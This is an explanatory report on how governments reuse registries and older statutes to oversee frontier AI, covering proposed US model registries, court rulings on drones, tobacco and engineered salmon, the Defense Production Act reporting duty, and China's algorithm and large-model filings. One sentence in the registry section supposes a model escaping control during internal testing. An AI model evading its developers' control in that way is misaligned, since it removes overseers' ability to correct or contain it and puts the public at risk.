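# How registries built for earlier technologies are reused to govern frontier AI

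## What registries do and why governments reuse them

A registry is an official record, kept by a public body, of people or things that the law requires someone to register. Countries have registries of births, land, companies, cars, pesticides and medical devices. When a new technology arrives, governments often bring it under a registration, filing or licensing system built for an older one, a practice called repurposing. Governments are now doing this with artificial intelligence. China has put large AI models into a registry it set up for algorithms, and medical regulators apply rules written for devices to language models. Lawyers and policy researchers have suggested regulating AI the way states approve drugs or license radio frequencies.

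In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) describes registration as a requirement that a person, a property or a type of good be known to a government agency before it can legally take part in the life of a country. She calls the result "legibility", a term from the political scientist James Scott. Registries have long been put to new uses. Early states mapped plots of land to know who owed tax on them, and much later the same kind of record let owners borrow money against their land, a use the tax collectors had not intended.

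### From filing to license

The weakest duty is a filing, which gives an authority required information without formally asking for permission. For example, anyone who starts a food business in England, Wales or Northern Ireland must send details to the local authority at least 28 days before trading. The Food Standards Agency's *Getting ready to start your food business* says registration is free and "can't be refused".

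A registry combines filing with a standing list. Officials can look up each item on the list by its identity, as they can look up a car by its identification number. Unlike a form that is simply filed away, an entry can go out of date or disappear from the list. A notification is a filing made before a particular event to give the authority time to prepare or step in. For example, the Council of the Isles of Scilly's *Temporary Event Notices* explains that the organizer of a small concert with a bar sends a temporary event notice to the council, the police and environmental health officers.

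Under an approval system, a state authority reviews evidence and decides whether a product may go on sale or a business may open. A café owner in England only has to register, but a slaughterhouse cannot start work until the Food Standards Agency approves it, according to Dudley Council's *Approval of food business premises*. Licensing goes further because the state keeps its power after the first decision. A license permits something otherwise forbidden, usually with conditions, and the state can usually withdraw it. After reviewing a gambling venue in Britain, a licensing authority may revoke the license, suspend it for up to three months, or change its conditions, according to the official notes on the gambling law, under *Sections 201 to 203*.

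A system's name is a poor guide to where it sits on this scale. In US federal law, the *Administrative Procedure Act* counts a "registration" and an "approval" as kinds of license. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) instead look at how much review officials do before the activity starts. By that test, some schemes called registration are really licensing, and a disclosure duty can work as a ban if complying costs enough. A filing or voluntary procedure is a de facto license if release without acceptance gets blocked or punished. China's registry partly fits this description, since some app stores there refuse new listings without a registration number, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026).

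Requirements can also become stricter over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a path in which AI companies first notify the government of large training runs, later have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually may need approval before training begins, as rocket operators do before a launch.

### Models, weights, services and applications

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at a given time. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, draft a contract and answer questions about chemistry. A model can stop being a frontier model without changing, because more capable models are released.

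People disagree about why frontier AI needs monitoring. Guha and colleagues quote a definition based on danger, which covers models whose capabilities might be "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Hadfield puts the frontier at the point where governments stop knowing what companies have built. These definitions can cover different models in practice, because the models officials know least about are not necessarily the most dangerous.

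The model is a large neural network, a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a typed question converted into numbers, into an output. Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights and the architecture, which is the plan for how the calculations fit together, make up a working copy of the model. Anyone with a copy can run it, alter it and pass it on. Some developers publish their weights, while others guard them closely.

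A service is a model that runs on someone's computers and answers requests over the internet, usually with added instructions, filters and usage logs. An application is a program that calls a service to do some job. For example, a pharmacy's app that sends a customer's question to an AI service and displays the reply may not contain a model. If the reply is dangerous, the fault could be in the model's weights, the service's filters or the pharmacy's instructions, and a different company may be responsible for each.

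Even the term "model" is ambiguous. GPT-3, which the American developer OpenAI released in 2020, was a family of eight models with 125 million to 175 billion weights, and at least fifty models now go by that name, according to *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024). Many of the variants come from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, which typically takes far less computing than the original training. Even so, fine-tuning can change a model's behavior greatly, as it did when it turned a text-completion model into the conversational ChatGPT. Registry designers therefore have to choose the unit of registration, meaning which of these things gets its own entry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the model is a poor basis for regulating frontier AI, and notes that rules aimed at firms could cover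 every model a firm develops, including those for internal use.

### Why reuse is attractive, and what worries people about it

The simplest reason governments reuse registries is that the legal power already exists. An agency that can read its statute to cover a new product does not have to wait for the legislature. Even the best-known proposal for a new registry, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), suggested that US officials might begin under existing laws on export controls and sensitive information. It would have placed the registry, at first, in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security.

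Qualified staff may be harder to find than legal power. A registry needs people who can check whether a filing is true, which for AI can require an in-depth audit. Guha and colleagues point out that no single US agency has authority over all AI systems, so such people have no obvious existing home. An older system at least has an office, a budget and forms that companies' lawyers know how to fill in. Reusing it is also quick. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of the same research, estimates that a licensing regime would need a dedicated agency and clear standards that would take months, if not years, to establish.

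Governments can also copy the pattern of an old system without using its statute. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) takes aviation, drug and nuclear regulators as models for approving frontier AI. Copying saves some design work, but the government still has to find the legal power and the staff.

Reusing existing registries probably worked well enough for AI until late 2022. As Hadfield describes it, a typical system then did one job, such as telling malignant tumors from benign ones or predicting which borrowers would default. It was part of a product or business process, and an identifiable company was responsible for it. A regulator who already supervised devices or banks could find the system and knew roughly what to ask about it.

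General-purpose models upset this arrangement. The standard worry about reuse is that officials who inherit a form also inherit its author's assumptions about what is dangerous. For example, a form for tumor-detecting software has boxes for the patient group and the error rate because the regulator who wrote it feared wrong diagnoses. A developer could fill in every box truthfully for a general-purpose model without mentioning that the model can help someone break into a computer network.

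Older registries tend to assume that regulators can check the answers they receive. This is harder with frontier AI, and better questions on the form would not fix that. Regulators can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and test it, and they can use published physics or biology to predict how it will behave. The most advanced AI models mostly sit on their developers' own computers, and Hadfield stresses that there is no science that predicts what a given model will be able to do.

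Still, this worry is easy to overstate, because some questions that older registries were built to answer apply unchanged to AI. McKernon and colleagues note that company registration makes lawsuits possible because it names someone who must accept the legal papers, and this is as useful for suing an AI developer as for suing a railway company.

### Registries designed for AI models

Governments can also design a new registry instead of reusing an existing one. Hadfield and colleagues proposed national registries for large generative models, with a threshold slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, about each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the weights and data files. Models would not have to pass a test, but it would be illegal to deploy an unregistered model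 or use its services. These registries differ from what software engineers call a "model registry", which is a company's private database of its own trained models, as the research group Convergence Analysis notes.

McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, developed this into a detailed design. Most of each entry would be confidential, but anyone could look up whether a model was registered. Developers would have to confirm or correct their entries twice a year.

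| Subject | What the developer would report | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name, address, contacts, including one for emergencies | Ownership and finances, at least at first |
| Openness | License terms; whether users can get the weights, training data or source code | |
| Size | Total weights, to within 10%, and the average number active in use | |
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations, including fine-tuning, to within 10% | |
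| Training data | Amount, to within 5%, and kinds of data | Sources and copyright status |
| Architecture | A high-level description | Anything that would let a rival copy it |
| Tests | Results of whatever evaluations the developer ran | Any particular test |
| Use | Main purposes in a few plain sentences; major other uses found during development | A full list of possible uses |
| Monitoring | What the developer tracks after release, and what would make it act | |

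The numbers in this table are easier to collect than the test results, which are what a government would most like to know. The registry would cover only the tests a developer chose to run. A company that never tested whether its model helps with biological weapons would have nothing to report on the subject, so even a form written for AI can miss AI's dangers. The design left testing voluntary because the available evaluations seemed too immature to make compulsory, which was a fair judgment in 2024.

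The claim in both proposals that registration is not licensing is only partly convincing. In Hadfield's latest version, commercial buyers would face penalties if they failed to check that a model was registered, perhaps at every call to the service, so suspending a registration would act as an "off-switch". She imagines a government using it when one developer discloses a dangerous capability that other developers have not yet looked for. If nobody may sell or buy a model without registration, and the state can suspend that registration, the system has most of the features of licensing. It lacks the power to refuse registration in the first place because a model looks unsafe. That difference is important, but it may matter little to a company whose registration has been suspended.

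### Five questions and a model to try them on

Comparing such different systems is easier with a fixed set of questions:

1. What is entered? It might be an algorithm, a model, a service, a device or a company.
2. What triggers entry? The trigger is the event or threshold that makes registration compulsory, such as a sale, a public release or an amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that training takes).
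3. Who files? With AI, the company that trained the model, the one that runs the service and the one that sells the application may all be different.
4. What must the filer show? A name and address may be enough, or the authority may want evidence of safety.
5. What can the authority then do? At one end it can only read the entry. At the other it can take the product off the market.

Applying each system to the same invented model, called Heron, also helps to compare them. Heron's developer trained it with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, used it inside the company for three months, and then offered it to the public through an online interface while keeping the weights private. Another firm later fine-tuned Heron with 10²⁴ operations, which added 1.25% to the training compute. The firm used the developer's tuning service, so it never held a copy of the weights.

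McKernon and colleagues give an example threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so Heron would not have to be registered on compute alone. Neither would the tuned version, at 8.1 × 10²⁵. But the threshold drops to 10²³, which Heron far exceeds, for a model trained mainly on data about a high-risk field such as cybersecurity or biological weapons, or shown to lower the barrier to entry in such a field. Unless Heron's training data was specialized, or it crosses one of the separate thresholds for data and size, it would have to be registered only if someone tested it, found that it lowers that barrier, and told the government.

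If somebody did, the developer would have to register Heron before public release, but the three months of internal use would go unrecorded while they were happening. The proposal acknowledges that a model can do harm in that period, for example if it escapes control during testing or if someone steals the weights. It sets the later date because an early entry would be less reliable and more burdensome, and expresses the hope that governments will eventually move the date earlier.

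The tuned version fits the registry less well. Once a family of models is registered, a new version needs a full entry only if it exceeds the family's most capable version by some margin (for example, 20%) in size, compute, data or score on a test of dangerous abilities. An extra 1.25% of compute is far below that margin, so unless a test showed a jump in ability, the registry would gain little more than a new name. The registry is also designed for a developer that keeps its own family of models up to date. Here the developer has the weights, while the second firm knows what it trained the model to do, so it is not obvious which should file.

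## When an old registration law covers a new technology

Governments reuse old registration systems for new technologies in three ways. First, a legislature or ministry can write a new law that points to the existing registry. China did this in 2023, when its rules for generative AI directed providers to the algorithm registry it had opened a year earlier. Second, an agency can announce, without a new law, that words already in its statute, such as "aircraft" or "drug", cover the new technology. Third, a government can build a new system that copies the design of an old one, as it would if it approved AI models the way it approves medicines.

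Most of the lawsuits concern the second route, because there is little to argue about when a legislature has named the technology. When an agency relies on a word that lawmakers chose decades before the technology existed, anyone who dislikes the result can ask a court whether the word covers the technology. American courts have answered that question for drones, cigarettes, salmon and laboratory tests. Their rulings are probably the best guide to what would happen if a US agency claimed authority over frontier AI under an existing statute.

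### Drones in the aircraft registry

US law has long required owners to register an "aircraft" before flying it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which keeps the registry, had never applied this requirement to model aircraft. For decades, it relied on voluntary safety guidelines for hobbyists, published in 1981. After small drones became popular and safety incidents rose, the FAA issued a rule in December 2015 that required owners of small drones, including hobbyists, to register.

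According to Kavanaugh (2017) in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta*, a judgment of the federal appeals court in Washington, the rule required owners to supply a name and addresses, pay $5, and mark every drone with a number from the FAA. Owners who failed to register risked fines and up to three years in prison. The fee was per person, while the old process was designed for airplanes and required more paperwork. The FAA relied on the old statute for its legal power but designed a much lighter process, which made administrative sense but hurt the agency in court.

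John Taylor, a hobbyist, pointed to a 2012 law in which Congress said the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". The FAA replied that the duty to register had always applied to every aircraft, and that it was only starting to enforce that duty for models. Kavanaugh disagreed because the registration rule created a new process, new fees and new penalties for people "who previously had no obligation to engage with the FAA".

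The court vacated (canceled) the rule only for model aircraft. Commercial drones, which the 2012 law did not protect, still had to be registered. The court did not need to rule on commercial drones, so its decision did not amount to approval of that requirement. Still, the contrast suggests that the FAA's real problem was the 2012 law rather than the word "aircraft".

Congress restored the rule in December 2017, about seven months after Taylor's victory, as the D.C. Circuit (2018) recounted in a later case. The new statute, quoted by the drone lawyers at Rupprecht Law, provided that the canceled rules "shall be restored to effect" on the day it became law. Drone registration had moved from the second route to the first, with the same form.

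### Cigarettes, salmon and one definition of a drug

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tried bolder readings of its main statute, which dates from 1938. The statute defines a drug to include anything, apart from food, "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", and its definition of a medical device contains nearly the same phrase. The FDA has used that phrase to claim authority over cigarettes and salmon. It lost on cigarettes and won on salmon, so the breadth of the wording cannot explain the different outcomes.

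In 1996 the FDA concluded that nicotine is a drug and that cigarettes are devices for delivering it. Tobacco companies made no medical claims, so the agency needed other evidence that they intended cigarettes to affect the body. *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (O'Connor, 2000) summarizes the agency's grounds: any reasonable manufacturer could foresee the effects, people smoked to get them, and companies had designed cigarettes to provide active doses of nicotine. The resulting rules were fairly modest, banning sales to people under 18, requiring shops to check the photo ID of buyers under 27, and restricting advertising.

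The Supreme Court rejected the FDA's claim by five votes to four, according to the O'Connor Institute. Writing for the majority, O'Connor considered what would follow if the FDA had read "intended" correctly, without deciding whether it had. The statute lets a device stay on the market only if there is reasonable assurance that it is safe for its intended use. The FDA had found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, so if cigarettes were devices, the agency would have to ban them. But Congress had passed six laws on tobacco and health since 1965, all on the assumption that sales would continue.

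The FDA argued that a ban would also be dangerous, because addicted smokers would suffer withdrawal and a black market would sell them something worse, so leaving cigarettes on sale was safer. O'Connor replied that the statute instead requires weighing a product's benefits and risks to the person using it. The FDA had also weakened its case by telling Congress for decades that it had no power over ordinary cigarettes.

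An agency that claimed authority over frontier models under an approval statute could face the same problem. To justify regulating the models, it would want to publish evidence that they are dangerous. If the statute allowed only safe products on the market, that evidence would support a ban that neither the agency nor Congress wanted.

The salmon case began when the company AquaBounty inserted DNA from two other fish into Atlantic salmon to make them reach full size in about half the usual time. The FDA reasoned that the inserted DNA is a drug because its maker intends it to change how the animal's body works. The agency approved it as a "new animal drug" in 2015, on conditions meant to keep the fish sterile and confined to tanks on land. Environmental and fishing groups sued.

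In *Institute for Fisheries Resources v. Hahn* (2019), the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the FDA's theory that a piece of DNA can be a drug. The challengers said that nobody would ordinarily call DNA a drug, and the judge answered that the statute's own definition overrides ordinary usage. They also said that the FDA was really regulating fish, because so many of its requirements concerned the tanks. The judge compared this to approving a medicine that makes patients temporarily contagious with mumps, on condition that they stay in quarantine. The FDA would still be regulating the medicine.

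The challengers relied on the tobacco ruling too, but here the history of legislation supported the FDA's authority. Congress had written no separate scheme for engineered animals. The few provisions it had passed, in 1988, 2004 and 2018, made sense only if the FDA was already reviewing these animals. For example, one barred drugs made with genetic engineering from a shortened application process, so they had to go through the full one.

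The FDA had won on its legal power, but the drug application still did not suit the fish. A second ruling in the same case, *Institute for Fisheries Resources et al v. Burwell et al* (Chhabria, 2020), considered the FDA's review. The agency argued that drug law let it weigh only the health of the treated animal, the person giving the drug and anyone who ate the animal. It had studied the danger to wild salmon because a separate environmental law required it to, but maintained that it had to ignore the results when deciding on approval.

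Chhabria rejected that argument and also found the study incomplete. The FDA had carefully estimated the chance that engineered salmon would escape, survive and form a wild population, and found it very low, but it had never worked out what would happen to wild salmon if they did. By the time he ruled, the agency had approved another site, in Indiana, relying heavily on the same analysis. Chhabria ordered the agency to finish the work and warned that an agency may never answer a question it leaves out of the first approval.

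### Courts now read the statutes for themselves

All these rulings except the last one on laboratory tests, described below, came while US judges still deferred to agencies to some degree. Under the Chevron doctrine, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains. The Supreme Court ended this requirement in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over whether fishing companies had to pay for the government observers on their boats. The court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, even when it is unclear.

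Agencies keep some advantages in court. If Congress has expressly given an agency discretion, courts must respect it and check only that the agency stays within its limits and reasons properly. Courts may also learn from an agency's technical knowledge, and earlier rulings that upheld agency actions under Chevron still stand. The Supreme Court noted that judges have traditionally given particular respect to a reading that an agency adopted around the time the law passed and has kept ever since. This last advantage is of little use for a new technology, because no agency can have decided in 1938, or even in 1990, that its statute covers large language models.

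*Loper Bright* would probably not have changed the earlier results. The FAA and the FDA lost over model aircraft and cigarettes even under the earlier doctrine, which favored agencies more, and the first salmon ruling rested on the statute's plain text. The change matters for unclear statutes, which most claims over frontier AI would involve.

A second obstacle, the major questions doctrine, grew partly out of the tobacco case. O'Connor wrote that Congress would not have delegated a decision of such "economic and political significance" in "so cryptic a fashion". In *West Virginia v. EPA*, a 2022 case about power plants, the Supreme Court made this a general rule that an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" for a decision of that size. A court can therefore reject even a plausible reading of an old statute if it would let an agency make such a decision.

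Requiring approval before a frontier model is released would very likely count as a major question, given the money and political attention involved, but requiring only a name, an address and a short description might not. Reusing an old registration law is therefore legally safest when the requirements are least demanding.

The FDA's rule on laboratory-developed tests was an early one to be struck down under the new approach. These are tests that a single laboratory creates and uses, such as a hospital's own genetic test. The FDA had long maintained that they were medical devices but had mostly chosen not to enforce the device rules against them. In May 2024 it added the words "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to its definition of diagnostic products. According to the FDA's *Laboratory Developed Tests*, a federal court vacated the rule on March 31, 2025,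 and the agency restored the old wording that September. MedTech Dive reported that the agency had declined to appeal, ending a decades-long effort.

The Texas court reasoned that a device is a physical thing, while a laboratory test is a professional service that trained people perform. It also noted that Congress had passed a separate law for laboratories in 1988 and put another agency in charge of it. National Law Review's *District Court Strikes Down FDA's LDT Rule* (2025) suggests that the decision, which applied *Loper Bright*, invites challenges to the FDA's treatment of other services as devices.

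The same distinction could matter for AI. Heron, the invented model from the previous section, reaches customers only through an online interface, so nobody outside the company receives a copy. A statute that covers "articles" might fit Heron less well than a model whose weights anyone can download, even though officials would find Heron harder to inspect. The distinction gives a developer only limited support, because it comes from one trial court's decision about people doing laboratory work, which is quite different from software answering requests.

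### The Defense Production Act and the first reports on frontier models

The first US duty to report on frontier models also came from an old statute. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War. The act is best known for letting the president put military orders ahead of civilian ones, but it also lets the president demand information from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. The Commerce Department had used this power for years to survey industries.

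The order applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. A company developing or planning such a model had to report:

- its training plans, and how it was protecting the training process from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were secured
- the results of tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or finding weaknesses in software.

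Companies also had to report very large computing clusters (those capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second). In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Companies would say whether they had done a training run above 10²⁶ operations or planned one within six months. The department would then send questions, which companies would have 30 days to answer. The department expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

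Heron, at 8 × 10²⁵ operations, would have escaped the reporting requirement unless its training data was mainly biological. If its developer had used three times as much computing, the government would have heard about Heron before training began, and so before the three months of internal use that the registry proposed by McKernon and colleagues would have missed. The old statute helped here because Congress wrote it to find out what industry could produce, so it was natural to ask about plans and facilities. The corresponding weakness is that the reports would have contained much less about what customers did with Heron after release.

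No court ruled on whether the Defense Production Act authorized the reporting duty. Critics argued that a law about defense supplies cannot support a standing duty to report on AI safety, which is very different from an occasional survey of an industry such as shipbuilding. But the statute expressly lets the president decide what information is necessary to administer it, and under *Loper Bright* courts must respect that kind of grant. The duty also required companies only to file information. The government's case looks considerably stronger than the FDA's case on cigarettes, though a court might still have objected to the requirement covering safety tests.

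The reporting duty ended instead because President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it and before the Commerce Department had finished its rule. The Defense Production Act had not changed, but the reporting depended on a president who wanted to use it. Officials have since turned to other old statutes for a June 2026 export order on access to AI models and a Federal Communications Commission inquiry into AI.

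### Why some extensions survived

The best predictor of the outcome in these cases is what Congress had already written about the particular technology. The FAA lost because of a law on model aircraft, and the FDA lost because of laws on tobacco. The FDA kept its authority over engineered salmon partly because Congress had written the few relevant laws on the assumption that the FDA was in charge. A weak federal law on frontier models, one that required only labels or published policies, could therefore undermine agencies' claims to authority under older and stronger statutes, as the tobacco labeling laws did.

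An agency's past statements and actions also matter, though less reliably. The FDA's repeated denials that it had authority over tobacco hurt it badly when it later tried to regulate it. Yet the FDA had claimed authority over laboratory tests for decades and still lost in court, perhaps because it had so rarely acted on the claim. An agency that suspects its statute covers frontier AI has some reason to say so early, even though that is when it knows least about the technology.

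Who sues also matters. Tobacco companies and laboratories sued to escape regulation. AquaBounty wanted the FDA's approval so that it could sell its fish, and it joined the salmon case on the agency's side. The challengers were outsiders who thought the FDA had been too lenient. Regulated companies, which would otherwise be the most determined opponents of extending an old law, may never challenge an extension they find useful. The same could be true of AI developers if registration brought them something they valued, such as access to government customers.

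These explanations are hard to separate with so few cases. The salmon approval also affected only one company, while the tobacco and laboratory rules affected whole industries, and judges may be less strict when less money is involved.

### The case for acting before the legislature

The main argument for stretching old statutes is that harm continues while legislatures are slow to act. The best example is tobacco. Congress gave the FDA power over cigarettes only in 2009, nine years after the ruling, as Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson* notes. The FDA had found that 82% of adult smokers had their first cigarette before they were 18, so its rules focused on sales to minors. If those rules would have worked even moderately well, the delay did great harm. Frontier AI changes much faster than cigarettes do, so even a two-year gap could cover several generations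 of models.

The alternative to an awkward old system may also be no system. The judge in the first salmon ruling asked the challengers which agency could regulate engineered animals if the FDA could not, and got no meaningful answer. He upheld the FDA's power on the text alone, but he plainly thought a "regulatory void" would be strange. Extending an old law to a new technology can be useful even if the extension fails. When Congress decided to register hobby drones, it could restore the FAA's canceled rule.

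The judges who ruled against agencies mostly did not dispute that the problems were real. O'Connor called tobacco perhaps the most significant single threat to public health in the United States, and Kavanaugh accepted that drone registration might improve safety. But they held that a real problem does not give an agency a power Congress has withheld. Their rulings were about who should decide, so they don't show that waiting to regulate is safe.

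A further, practical objection is that an agency that stretches an old statute may stop looking for something better. In 2009, on the day the FDA published its guidance on engineered animals, it turned down a petition for rules written specially for them, saying it already had "a comprehensive regulatory framework in place". Eleven years later, Judge Chhabria found that the FDA had approved its first engineered food animal without addressing what the fish might do to wild salmon.

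The case for acting early on frontier AI is much stronger for filing requirements than for approval requirements. A reporting duty is easier to defend in court, easy to drop if it proves misguided, and likely to produce evidence that a legislature would need anyway. An approval requirement based on a doubtful reading of an old law could occupy developers and officials for years before a judge strikes it down. The FDA, for example, proposed its rule on laboratory tests in October 2023 and lost in court in March 2025, so regulation of the tests stayed as it had been before.

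## What is registered: China's algorithm registry and large AI models

Several times since 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has written new rules that refer to a registry it already ran, so it never had to persuade a court that a large AI model is a kind of algorithm. Most of the procedure carries over each time. The CAC first registered recommendation algorithms, then services and, in practice, now registers models. The condition that triggers registration comes from rules about internet forums and has hardly changed.

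### How a rule for forums came to cover chatbots

The Chinese word for this kind of filing is *beian*, roughly "putting on record". Website owners also file with the authorities and display the number they receive. A website filing mainly identifies the site's operator to officials, but it still matters for AI products. *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, a guide from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, warns that a company may have to explain why one firm filed the website and another filed the algorithm behind it.

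The registry also draws on an earlier security assessment for services that might sway public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网新闻信息服务新技术新应用安全评估管理规定* (2017), a set of rules for online news, tied the level of assessment to a new feature's potential influence on opinion and its capacity to mobilize people. A year later the CAC extended the idea to the internet generally, with rules covering services "having public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity" (available in English in DigiChina's *Translation*, 2018). These include forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos and live streams, and any other service that gives people a channel for their opinions or could "incite the public to engage in specific activities".

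The phrase "public opinion properties" describes what a service could do, regardless of what its users are saying. A recipe forum has them because its members could start discussing a protest. When the rules came out, the China Media Project explained that the CAC wanted safeguards in any service able to influence the news cycle, set the public agenda or support collective action. Providers had to assess whether they verified users' identities, logged users' posts and could stop unlawful content from spreading. They had to submit a report before launch, and another if their audience grew enough to change their influence. Officials reviewed the reports on paper and could order a provider to repeat the assessment.

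*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) follows the registry back to a dispute over Toutiao, a news app from ByteDance (later the creator of TikTok) whose algorithm picked stories for each reader. The Communist Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for giving a story prominence, but Toutiao's founder said in 2016 that the app needed no editor-in-chief. In 2018, the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. Rules that took effect on March 1, 2022 created the algorithm registry. Anyone running a recommendation algorithm with public opinion properties had to file a description and a self-assessment within 10 working days of starting the service.

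The next rules covered "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for using AI to generate or alter text, images, sound and video. Worries about face-swapping videos prompted them. The CAC and two ministries signed the rules on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their filing duty covered chatbots almost by accident. The rules also added a second kind of filer, the "technical supporter", which supplies the technology to companies that serve the public.

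Rules written specifically for generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 17 requires a generative AI service with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization to undergo a security assessment and file under the 2022 recommendation rules. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, by the lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023), reports that a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT two weeks before the rules took effect, telling developers that the apps lacked the permits needed to operate in China.

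The latest rules, in force since July 15, 2026, cover AI companions, which are services that imitate a human personality to offer continuing emotional interaction. A provider must submit a safety assessment before launch and again on reaching 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Provincial officials review the assessment reports every year. The rules exclude work assistants and question-answering services. Companion providers must also make all the filings required by earlier rules. The new rules address emotional dependence, especially among children and the elderly, which earlier rules did not target, but audience size still helps determine when an assessment is required, as it did in 2018.

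Officials can apply a filing trigger written for forums without technical knowledge, because it depends only on whether the public can use the service. But it does not separate powerful models from weak ones. A novelty poem generator open to everyone may need a filing, while a model that can find flaws in banking software may not if only its developer's staff use it.

### One model with two entries

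In the registry's first months, an entry described one algorithm doing one job. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, examined the first 30 entries, which the CAC published in August 2022. According to the entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform, the algorithm adds up a topic's popularity in searches, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the total by a rate of interaction. Although Sheehan and Du remark that an outsider could have guessed this, it was clear what the entry described.

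*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reports that the search company Baidu filed its large language model, ERNIE, twice under the deep synthesis rules. Its author, Bit Wise, is a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk who interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. One entry lists Baidu as the service provider for its consumer app and website, and the other lists it as technical supporter for products it sells to businesses. The unit of registration had become the service, meaning a model offered in a particular role to particular customers.

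This makes sense for a regulator of online content, because a consumer app and a business product need different filters and reach different people. It works less well as a record of models, because anyone counting entries would count ERNIE twice. Zhong Lun adds that a firm that buys the technology from a supplier must make its own filing as a service provider, even if the supplier has already filed, so a popular model could appear in dozens of entries under other companies' names.

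Since 2023 the unit of registration has in practice moved again, from services toward models. The CAC set up a separate and more demanding filing for generative AI, which Chinese lawyers call the "large model" filing. Officially it still covers "services". But the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised in August 2024 to "optimize the filing process for large models", and the agency now tells operators of live applications to display the name and filing number of the model they use. If a model gives the same dangerous answer in fifty apps, officials can trace the answer to that model, which would have been hard with a registry of services alone. However, a name may not identify a model precisely, since many different models have been called GPT-3.

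### Two filings, and a lighter one for apps

A company launching a public chatbot in China normally completes two filings. Bit Wise found that it typically starts with the ordinary algorithm filing, which is largely a formality. Many products need only this filing, but if a product is generative and open to the public, the authorities then expect the large model filing, which involves several rounds of testing. Officials read "open to the public" broadly, and some products intended only for businesses may also need the second filing.

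No published rule set out this second procedure when it began. One lawyer told Bit Wise, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." Accounts differed on whether companies start the process or wait for the CAC to ask, and on whether provincial offices test models or only forward the papers to Beijing.

The arrangement has lasted, and Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call it "dual filing". They write that the algorithm filing goes to the central CAC and the generative AI filing goes to its provincial offices. In their example of a product with a search algorithm, a ranking algorithm and a generative model, the first two need the algorithm filing and the generative model needs the generative AI filing. Elsewhere they write that generative algorithms must go through both, which matches Bit Wise's account. The boundary between the filings is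 probably not very firm, since even specialists describe it in two ways.

The developer of an application that directly calls an already filed model, as the pharmacy app in the first section might, only has to register the application with the local CAC office. Officials do not repeat the testing for each app because the underlying model has already been through it. An earlier technical standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024, translated by CSET), required companies building on another firm's foundation model to choose a filed one. The national standard based on it drops this requirement, but app developers still have a strong reason to choose a filed model, since only apps that call one qualify for local registration.

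### What the companies hand over

For the algorithm filing, a company first submits information about itself, including who is responsible for algorithm security and what policies they follow. It then describes the algorithm, uploads a self-assessment of its risks, and lists the products that use it. The public sees about a page of this. Sheehan and Du worked out from screenshots in the registry's user manual that the confidential part asks for the name and source of every dataset used in training, and whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. They found no sign that the government receives the algorithm's code.

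The generative AI filing adds five attachments. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025, sets out what several of them should contain. According to its introduction, the standard supports "filing and registration management". The minimums below come from *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation of the standard by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

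| Attachment | What it is | What the standard expects |
|---|---|---|
| Safety self-assessment | The company's report on its data, model and safeguards | At least 90% of sampled answers free of 31 listed risks |
| Service agreement | The terms users accept | A warning about intellectual property risks in generated content |
| Annotation rules | Instructions for the people who label training data | Separate rules for teaching the model skills and teaching it safety |
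| Blocked keywords | Words used to detect forbidden content | At least 10,000, updated weekly |
| Test questions | Prompts meant to draw out risky answers | At least 2,000, updated monthly |

The company also needs two smaller sets of at least 500 questions each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set has to include questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse every political question. The standard also bars the company from collecting training data from a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy" content.

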